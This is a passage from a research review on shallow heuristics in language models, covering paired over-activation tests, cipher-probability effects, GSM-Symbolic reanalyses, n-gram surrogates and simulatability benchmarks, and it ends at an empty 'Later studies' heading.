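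Li and colleagues tested three prompts of this kind on four models, using both versions of their 100 pairs. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions the goal required, and the third to give the steps or resources the goal involved. They measured the change in selectivity, which is the change in p_A minus the change in p_R. A prompt that only makes a model more cautious raises both probabilities without raising selectivity.

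Only one of the 12 combinations produced a significant improvement. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy on the Active items unchanged but raised its over-activation by five points, which a test with only Active items would have missed. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 31 points and hardly changed its accuracy on Active items.

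With conditions listed, the share of the 500 prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten trials rose from 51% to 58%. This overall gain came from the rewrites without the constraint. On the conflict items, which listing conditions was meant to help with, the share fell from 67% to 57%.

GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain. On the 500 prompts, its share rose from 72% to 82% on the conflict items and from 59% to 71% on the rewrites. Because it improved on both sides, one-sided scoring cannot explain why the benefit disappeared on the validated pairs. Li and colleagues say they cannot attribute the difference to any single factor, since the two tests also differ in items, format and grading. The format may matter a good deal, because the validated pairs required the model to give its choice on the first line. A model without a separate reasoning stage therefore had to choose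 before it could list any conditions, and Jo blames this order for the failures of the longer prompt. The result is good evidence that these prompts don't help in that format, but weaker evidence about prompts that let the model reason first.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tried similar prompts on ten models with a different set of 100 scenarios and found much more harm. Accuracy with the constraint rose by only 1 to 4 points on average, but the gap between it and accuracy without the constraint grew by 44 to 47 points, which means the models had begun to apply constraints almost everywhere.

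Grading errors can create this pattern. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from the validated pairs. A program had already identified the option each answer chose, so the correct grades were known. When the grading instructions described the constraint from the Active version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 correct Removed answers as wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly.

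The error of a one-sided test also depends on the scenarios. In the set that Li, Krishnan and Padman used, GPT-OSS-120B was 19 points less accurate with the constraint than without it. By the identity above, a one-sided test on those scenarios would understate the model's balanced accuracy by about 9 points, whereas one on the validated pairs overstates it by 6. A description that calls a model "too cautious" or "not cautious enough" should therefore specify the scenarios, because the label depends partly on them.

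Wu and colleagues also report that short prompts greatly reduce models' failures on their impossible requests. Since every request in their collection is flawed, this result doesn't show whether the same prompts would also make models object to reasonable requests.

### Models released since mid-2026

The ten models in the paired test answered in July 2026, and newer models have since replaced many of them. Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, an undated page, shows one answer each from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. All four chose driving and explained that the car had to be at the car wash. Of the 35 models in another undated Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 chose driving.

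By then the question was famous. In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM research scientist Marina Danilevsky says it no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the internet. Claude Fable 5 called it "a classic trick question" in its answer. This is consistent with having seen the question before, but a model could also recognise the trick without having seen it.

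Pairing test items offers some protection against memorized answers. A model that has only learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will also recommend driving to someone who just wants to buy a gift card there, and will get that item wrong. If the gift-card version becomes well known too, the test needs new pairs. For example, one item could require taking a boat to a repair dock, and the other could be an errand that doesn't require moving the boat.

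## Testing general-purpose models whose training data is unknown

A researcher can count how many of a fine-tuned classifier's training examples support a heuristic, as the HANS paper did for word overlap in MNLI. Such a count is rarely possible for a general-purpose model because most developers do not publish the training text. Even when they do, the text runs to trillions of tokens without labels, so it is unclear which passages are examples of a task.

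Researchers have derived candidate heuristics for these models from how they are trained, or from statistics of public text that probably resembles their training data. They have also taken problems that are very likely in a model's training data and altered them so that the original solution no longer works.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of text from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted from this that a model would be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where the right answer does not depend on probability.

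Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

One of their tasks is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so the first factor is zero for every other sentence and the second should not matter. But a network estimates these probabilities imperfectly and gives some probability to sentences that nearly fit. Suppose a coded sentence ends in "a bridge of their owl". If the model estimates that "owl" is 50 times more likely than "own" to produce the code, but that "own" is 1,000 times more probable in that position, it will favour "own" by 20 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's answers should look as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it does so.

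They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on rot-13, the cipher with a shift of 13, using three sets of 100 sentences:

- Probable sentences came from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- For less probable ones, a program replaced some words with unlikely words of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- For the least probable, it shuffled those words: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

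GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Other tasks with a single right answer showed the same tendency.

| Task for GPT-4 | Probable answers | Improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

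In the swapping task, an improbable answer also means an improbable input, so the two influences are hard to separate there.

Lower accuracy on strange sentences could have many causes, so a stronger test is whether the theory also predicts the wrong answers. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one. Each changed sentence is a conflict item for the rule "write the most probable sentence that nearly fits". Both models wrote the probable sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl", and "others" instead of "otters" in a sentence about a plan to collaborate.

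Preferring probable answers is useful on most inputs. A person decoding a real message would also use the context to correct slips, and would lose that help if the message were a random string of words. The preference fits the definition of a heuristic well, because it often leads to the right answer and researchers had to construct unusual inputs to make it fail.

### Common and rare versions of a task

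Given their training objective, models should also do better on tasks that occur often in the training text. McCoy and colleagues could not count occurrences in OpenAI's data, so they used C4, a public collection of web text. The most common cipher shifts in C4 were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and under 3% on all the others. A shift of 2 requires no more work than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain the gap between them.

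References to alphabetical order appear in C4 about 150 times as often as references to reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order. Sorting numbers serves as a control, because references to ascending and descending order are similarly frequent. GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order, which suggests that reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

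The substitute data does not fit GPT-4's results perfectly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's data may contain a different mix of documents. That is plausible, but a theory is harder to refute if any mismatch can be explained by unknown data.

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether these effects persist in OpenAI's o1-preview, which was also trained to reason before answering. They found that answer probability still affected accuracy. On ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was much more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap between its accuracy on the least and most probable answers was no smaller.

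With o1-preview, the effect of task frequency mostly disappeared, at least in accuracy. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, whereas GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. But scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On shift ciphers, it also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the answers were less probable.

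OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning but reported its length in tokens, which provided a second measure of difficulty. The model used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though its accuracy was nearly equal on both. In sorting and two other tasks, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens, so task frequency affected o1-preview only in some cases.

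### Conclusions that are already known

A model's training text also contains facts, which may interfere when the model judges whether a premise implies a hypothesis. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the heuristic "if the hypothesis is known to be true, answer that the premise implies it". They could not check which facts were in the training data, so they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown.

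The verb phrase in each premise was then replaced with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that Bush is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. After this change, the hypothesis almost never followed from the premise. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had called the hypothesis true as when they had not.

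Some of those answers were right, because 9.6% of the random pairs turned out on inspection to be accidental entailments. The wording of the task is a bigger concern. The question is "Given [premise], is it true that [hypothesis]?", and a reader could reasonably say yes to any true hypothesis, whatever the premise. However, the prompts also included four worked examples with explanations, and telling the models to ignore outside knowledge changed the results little, so a simple misunderstanding of the question is less likely.

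Another test changed the names in inferences but kept the logic the same. For example, "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other exporter and product. The table shows the percentage of true entailments that each model recognised.

| Names in both sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders, such as "location X" | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
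| Other names, rare in news text | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Other names, common in news text | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

The original names evidently helped GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The evidence that they helped LLaMA is weaker, because its score fell only 1.5 points with placeholders. Its score fell more with common names, but that may be because some of the sentences were odd, such as one in which Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples.

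McKenna and colleagues also compared items on which the heuristic gives the right answer with items on which it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on the first group and 11 on the second. Most of this 74-point gap must have a cause other than known facts, such as a difference in difficulty between the two groups. When placeholders replaced the names, GPT-3.5 called almost none of the hypotheses true, yet the gap was still 48 points. The same change reduced the gap from 57 points to 18 for LLaMA and from 48 to 12 for PaLM, so known facts may account for more of the gap in those models.

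Word frequency is another cause. Specific words are usually rarer than general ones, and an inference usually runs from the specific to the general, such as from "sprint" to "run". Answering "entailment" when the premise's verb is rarer than the hypothesis's is therefore a workable heuristic. The researchers estimated frequencies from Google's counts of words in books. With random premises and placeholder names, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise's wording was rarer than the hypothesis's.

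A model that relies on known facts behaves much like the hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier, since both can ignore the premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the classifiers' behaviour to quirks of a labelled dataset and the reliance on facts to pretraining. The evidence for the role of pretraining is that LLaMA and PaLM relied on facts without any further training. A better-built inference dataset would therefore correct the classifiers' behaviour but not the reliance on facts.

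### Sentence templates tied to subjects

Certain sentence structures may also correlate with certain topics in the training text. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) define a template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun. They ask whether a model learns to answer from the template when it should use the meaning.

They began by creating the association themselves. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 facts and gave each type of fact its own template. Every fact about a country, for instance, said that X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y. The wording was deliberately vague, so that it did not reveal the subject. They then tested the models on the same types of fact with the usual template or with one from another subject. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

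| Change to the wording | Usual template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model lost more than half its accuracy when a fact appeared in the wrong template. Unfamiliar wording cannot explain the whole drop, because a paraphrase in the right subject lowered accuracy by only 10 points. It might explain most of the drop in the smallest model, where accuracy fell from 93% to 42% with the wrong template and to 53% with a paraphrase.

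The result for random words does not fit the researchers' description. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough to trigger the answer, the model should have stayed accurate with random words in the usual template, but it scored 13%. The high score with antonyms shows that the model did not depend on the exact meaning. A better description might be that it relies on familiar phrasing, which survives when a few words are replaced but not when all of them are.

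Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, using templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions for fine-tuning. They did not know which templates a model had seen with which items, so they treated the combinations the model answered correctly as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. When synonyms were substituted, GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets correctly for 69% of the familiar combinations and 36% of the unfamiliar ones.

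This method would produce a gap even without any link between templates and subjects, because a model that answers a prompt wrongly, for whatever reason, is likely to fail again after a synonym is substituted. The samples also seem very small, since all four of GPT-4o-mini's scores on familiar combinations in the same task are multiples of one eighth. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they cannot confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. The fine-tuning experiment is good evidence that models can learn such associations, but it is not known whether commercial models have done so.

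### Altering a familiar problem

The remaining approach is to take a problem that models solve and change something that should not affect the answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies the resulting errors as robustness failures, in which performance that seemed adequate turns out to be unstable under minor variations. Instability alone does not identify a heuristic, so the change must be one for which the suspected heuristic predicts a particular error.

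An early example is SVAMP, a 2021 set of arithmetic word problems by Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal. They had found that solvers at the time could answer many existing problems with the question removed, apparently by combining the numbers in a typical way. SVAMP varies such problems, sometimes by asking a different question about the same story.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics whose questions had probably leaked into training data. They turned 100 of its questions into templates whose names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names, which made little difference.

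Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The small model Phi-3-mini lost over 65 percentage points on such problems, and o1-preview also did significantly worse. The researchers concluded that models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

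### Larger numbers and chance variation

Two sets of critics have since reanalysed the changed-number results. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) first examines the variation in scores between versions, which the original paper had found striking. If a model has a constant chance p of solving each problem, its score will still vary from one set of 100 problems to the next, with a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)) problems. Llama 3 8B scored 74% on the original questions. For p = 0.74, the standard deviation is 4.4 problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%. The model's scores on the 50 new sets ranged from roughly 69% to 81%, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

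The article also points out that the new problems may involve harder arithmetic. One original question is about 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls, but its template allows only totals from 100 to 500, with 85 to 200 bouncy balls. The article measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate their chance of getting all three calculations in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This difference of 4.5 points compares with an actual drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the two estimates differed by less than a point. Because the calculation covers only one template, it can only suggest that the whole set has this problem.

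In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) tested the idea on the full set. They reran 20 of the open models and fitted a regression that gives each of the 100 templates its own level of difficulty, because the 50 versions of a question are not independent tests. The drop was statistically significant in eight models.

They then added a measure of number size to the regression, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in the question. This is 5.1 for the toy question, which mentions 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 7.8 for a version with 60, 50, 70 and 300. The new problems had larger numbers overall, and after controlling for this, the drop remained significant in only four of the eight.

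In the revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their choice of numbers by saying that the ranges closely follow the original benchmark and stay within limits where models calculate accurately. The reanalysis counts against this defense for some models, because larger numbers predicted more errors in four of the eight.

There may still have been a modest drop across all the models, including the other 12, because the reanalysis had only 100 original questions, too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points in any one model. 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions, which would be very unlikely by chance if their results were independent, but they are not, because all the models answered the same 100 questions.

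Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. The drop in phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a Python program and a computer ran it, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. The drop in gemma-2b disappeared when the model first listed the given quantities, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. The only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data were gemma-2-9b and Mathstral. The researchers acknowledge that they are guessing from the models' behaviour, but their diagnoses are a good reason not to describe all eight models by one heuristic.

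### When an irrelevant clause looks relevant

The problems with irrelevant clauses raise a different doubt, because a solver might reasonably assume that the speaker wants to leave out the five small kiwis. In ordinary conversation, people seldom mention such a detail unless it matters.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. It accepted a clause saying that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one saying that a review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could affect the number of points.

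With all the clauses included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. With only the 117 clauses that passed, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models, but its data suggest that the results changed because the problems were different, not because the models had improved. The post tested the version of GPT-4o that was available when the original paper appeared. That version had dropped from 94.9% to 63.0% in 2024, but showed no clear drop on the filtered problems.

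The filter may have removed the most tempting clauses along with the ambiguous ones, leaving 117 that are easy to ignore. The selection also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, would have kept 36%. Neither model's judgement shows how people read the problems, so the unfiltered problems still need to be given to human solvers. If most of them also answered 185, the item would be ambiguous, and if most answered 190, the models' error would be real.

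One result from the original paper counts against the charitable reading, at least for small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. A model that had merely misunderstood the purpose of such clauses should have learned from these examples to ignore them, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

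### Telling the explanations apart

A lower score on altered problems can have at least four causes, which predict different errors and respond to different changes.

| Cause | Error to expect | Change that should restore accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | the answer the rule gives | removing the cue without making the problem easier |
| Memorised problem | the answer to the original | going back to the original |
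| Harder problem | scattered slips | smaller numbers, or a calculator |
| Reasonable reading | the answer people also give | stating what the question means |

The toy question illustrates the second row. In a version with 300 toys, the right answer is 120 bouncy balls. A model that had memorised the original question would answer 14, while one that made an arithmetic slip would be more likely to answer 110 or 121. Both errors lower accuracy by the same amount, so reporting only accuracy discards the best evidence about their cause.

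A model can memorise a problem without memorising it word for word. In GSM-Symbolic, accuracy with new names stayed close to accuracy on the original questions, so the models were not just matching the whole text, but they might still have memorised the numbers and steps. A fresh set of problems of the same difficulty can test for this without altering old ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention one such set, GSM1K, which was written to match GSM8K in style and complexity and kept private so that it would not leak. GSM1K can show that a model does better on familiar problems, but not which rule it uses on the new ones.

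Giving the model a calculator is not a perfect test for the third row either. Results on GSM-Ranges, a 2025 dataset that puts much larger numbers into GSM8K problems, suggest that large numbers often disrupt a model's choice of steps as well as its arithmetic, as Długosz and colleagues note.

The kiwi problem fits both the first row and the last, because "subtract any quantity mentioned as an exception" and a reasonable reading of the question both give 185. Adding a sentence saying that Oliver keeps the small kiwis too could separate the two explanations. A model that followed the heuristic would still subtract five, while one that had misread the original question would no longer do so. The substitution of "owl" for "own" isn't ambiguous in this way, because the instructions say to decode each letter and no reading of them makes "own" correct.

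### Which effects remain in recent models

Most of the evidence concerns models that their developers have since replaced.

| Effect | Newest model tested | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable answers | o1-preview | October 2024 | still large |
| Rare versions of a task | o1-preview | October 2024 | mostly gone, except on harder items |
| Known conclusions | GPT-4 | 2023 | present |
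| Sentence templates | GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick | September 2025 | inconclusive |
| Changed numbers | open models under 30 billion parameters, from 2024 or earlier | May 2026 | significant in 8 of 20 |
| Irrelevant clauses | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | no clear drop on filtered problems |

Researchers tried only the irrelevant clauses on a leading model of 2026, so these results do not show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still favour probable answers or known conclusions. Two effects from earlier sections have more recent support. Researchers still found the car-wash type of failure in leading models in July 2026, and reliance on surface cues in MNLI in November 2026.

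The o1-preview study offers a way to update the older results. If a model solves nearly every item, its accuracy will show no effect of any cue, whether or not the model relies on one. The test must therefore be hard enough that the model makes some mistakes, and the common and rare versions must be made harder by the same amount. For a model that reasons before it answers, the number of reasoning tokens can show that one version is harder even when every answer is right.

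## Measuring how well simple rules predict a model's output

Conflict items show which of two rules a model follows when the rules disagree, but such disagreements may be rare in the text the model normally handles. Researchers measure how much of the model's ordinary behaviour a simple rule covers by using a surrogate, a simple model fitted to predict another model's outputs. For a language model, the surrogate predicts either the next token the model produces or the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens.

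### Agreement and accuracy

A surrogate's agreement is how often it gives the same output as the model. Its accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, which for ordinary text means the token that comes next. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) gives examples from a children's story of predictions that count toward only one of these measures. After "Roxy loved to", where the next word was "climb", the surrogate and the model both predicted "play", so the surrogate matched the model's prediction but was incorrect. Elsewhere in the story, after "She", the surrogate correctly predicted "climb" (the start of "climbed"), but the model predicted "would".

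A simple model's accuracy at predicting text is easy to mistake for its agreement with a transformer. For example, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a model from counts of word sequences in 5 trillion tokens of text. It predicts the next token in text correctly 47% of the time, but its agreement with any particular transformer could be higher or lower.

### N-gram rules

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. The simplest n-gram rule finds every place in the training data where the last few tokens of the context occur, and predicts whatever came next most often. If the context ends in "the tired dog", that exact phrase may be too rare to be useful. Nguyen therefore lets a rule keep each recent token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. Dropping "tired" gives the pattern "the dog", while a wildcard gives "the * dog", which also matches "the brown dog".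 The rule then assigns a token t the probability

(number of times t follows the pattern) / (number of times any token follows it).

If "the * dog" occurred 200 times and "slept" followed it 30 times, the rule would give "slept" a probability of 15%. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules.

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion on Wikipedia. At each token of some held-out text, a program compared every rule's probabilities with the model's and picked the closest rule. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was

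d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|,

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. The table shows how often the chosen rule and the model had the same most probable token.

| Rules available, with up to seven tokens of context | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One procedure fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| The last few tokens, with the number chosen each time | 65.6% | 52.8% |
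| The same, but rules may also drop tokens | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| The same, but rules may also use wildcards | 78.0% | 65.0% |

The fixed procedure uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data. With a different measure of distance, the full set of rules reached 78.9% and 67.7%, the paper's main results.

A rule can match the model's top token without matching its probabilities. With the full set of rules, the average distance between the best rule's probabilities and the model's was still 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, so on average even the best rule assigned over a quarter of the probability differently from the model.

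Model size made little difference to agreement with the best rule. Between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the models' accuracy on Wikipedia rose from 50.0% to 54.9%, while their agreement with the rule rose only from 63.8% to 65.0%.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the output

The program chose each rule after seeing the model's output, so the 78% doesn't measure how often the rules could predict that output in advance. If three rules predict "slept", "barked" and "ran", and the model's top token is any of these, one rule will match, but we couldn't have known beforehand which one. Nguyen mentions the extreme case of a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, which would always contain a match but wouldn't describe the model's behavior.

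Nguyen responds that larger sets of rules also came closer to the model's full probabilities, which rules that each assign all probability to one token could not do in general. This excludes that extreme case but doesn't remove the advantage of hindsight, since adding rules to a set can never increase the distance between the model's probabilities and the closest rule.

The top two rows of the table use the same kind of pattern and differ only in how the program chooses the number of tokens to use. Choosing that number after seeing the model's output raised agreement by 8.9 points on both corpora, which gives an idea of how much hindsight helps. The lower rows combine better patterns with more hindsight, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed to the further gains.

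Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because an explanation would require knowing in advance when and why a particular rule applies. Nguyen also trained five copies of the model that differed only in the order of the training data. Where the copies gave similar predictions, a single n-gram rule usually fitted them well, even if the context was rare. A user can therefore use agreement between copies to identify which predictions probably follow some rule, but not which rule they follow. To predict the model's output, one would need a procedure that chooses the rule from the context alone, and would have to test it on new text.

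### One formula for every word

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoid this problem by using the same formula for every word. They predict the log-probability that a model gives to the actual next word from three quantities:

log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × log 5-gram probability + b₃ × similarity.

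A word's frequency is how common it is overall, and its 5-gram probability is how often it follows the previous four words. Its similarity to the context is how close its vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, is to the average vector of the words in the context.

The researchers fitted the four coefficients separately to each of 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers took the test sentences from the web and left out any that occurred in the training data.

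The share of variance explained, R², peaked early in training at 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the model. It then dropped, but after the first 128 steps it never went below 0.5 for any model. The values were almost the same on about 39,000 words not used to fit the formula.

The coefficients changed in a similar order in all the models. The weight on frequency rose first, then fell as the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. Similarity mattered from early on. Larger models moved further from frequency than smaller ones. Nguyen saw a comparable shift, in which predictions moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer while still getting closer to those that use six or seven.

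The formula fits best when the model has learned little more than which words are common. The fit dropped furthest in the largest transformers, which by then also scored higher on benchmarks than the smaller ones. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models were using more complex cues. If so, the formula misses much of what makes a large model useful.

An R² of 0.5 also leaves large errors. If the log-probabilities in a test set have a standard deviation of 3, the errors have a standard deviation of 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1, so a typical predicted probability is off by a factor of about eight. Some of the explained variance may come from the difference between words like "the" and rare words, and predicting that difference explains little about how the model chooses between two plausible nouns.

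### Heuristics that come and go during training

The formula has no correct rule to compete with, because nobody can write one down for ordinary text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, therefore used questions with a known answer, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France is much smaller, but the training text of the OLMo 2 models mentions it about three times as often, so this is a conflict item for the heuristic "pick the more familiar country". (Comparisons such as 110 cm with 1.2 m allow a similar approach.)

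At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices. The regression used the two countries' frequencies in the training text so far, their true areas, and a constant for any preference for the country named first or last. Since every pair appeared in both orders, the constant could not reflect a preference for a particular country. They then removed one feature at a time and recorded how much the regression's agreement with the model fell.

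Small models, with 163 million parameters, were trained on natural text plus some artificial comparison sentences. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the models' choices followed frequency, then position, then true area as training progressed. With 1%, the position phase disappeared. With 0.01% or none, the models never learned the task and kept choosing by position.

To test whether word frequencies caused the first phase, the researchers selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often. With this text, that phase was much weaker. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the researchers acknowledge that selecting different text also changes the topics it covers.

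The public checkpoints of OLMo 2 showed the same order. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past choosing by position, while those with 13 and 32 billion learned to compare areas. When a question asks which item is smaller, the more familiar item is usually the wrong answer. Frequency was still the most important feature in eight of nine such tasks at the largest model's earliest checkpoint, so partial knowledge of the right answers cannot explain the importance of frequency.

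Removing features one by one can understate a feature's importance, because a correlated feature can partly replace it. Larger countries tend to get more mentions (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a small drop after removing either feature does not prove that it is irrelevant. Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often, so the frequency heuristic had weakened but not disappeared.

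### Can an explanation help someone predict the model?

A description in words yields predictions only when a reader applies it. Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output when the input changes.

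*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) turned this into an automatic benchmark, with GPT-4 as the reader. Its yes/no questions cover 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, and have no objectively correct answer. With factual questions, GPT-4 could have predicted a competent model's answers just by answering correctly. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and the test questions fill some of these with phrases that never occur in the training questions. For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions, each with the model's probability of answering "yes", and estimated that probability for the test question.

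The table shows the average error for two models, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Basis of the prediction | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer in the training questions | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression, without GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
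| Plus a similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Plus the model's own reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plus the words that got the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Plus the words ranked by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No kind of explanation reliably improved on the examples alone. GPT-4 was barely better than logistic regression. On one topic, situational awareness, Vicuna's own reasoning raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

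To check whether GPT-4 could use an explanation at all, Mills and colleagues also tested it on an artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough description of which blanks mattered most, and in which direction, cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Ten human readers also did no better overall with the explanations than without them, though some explanations helped them with hiring decisions.

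The negative result applies to explanations of individual answers. None of the four methods produced a general rule like the heuristics researchers propose for inference models. The rough description of the artificial model was closest to such a rule, and it worked well, but the people who wrote it already knew how the model produced its answers.

### Later studies

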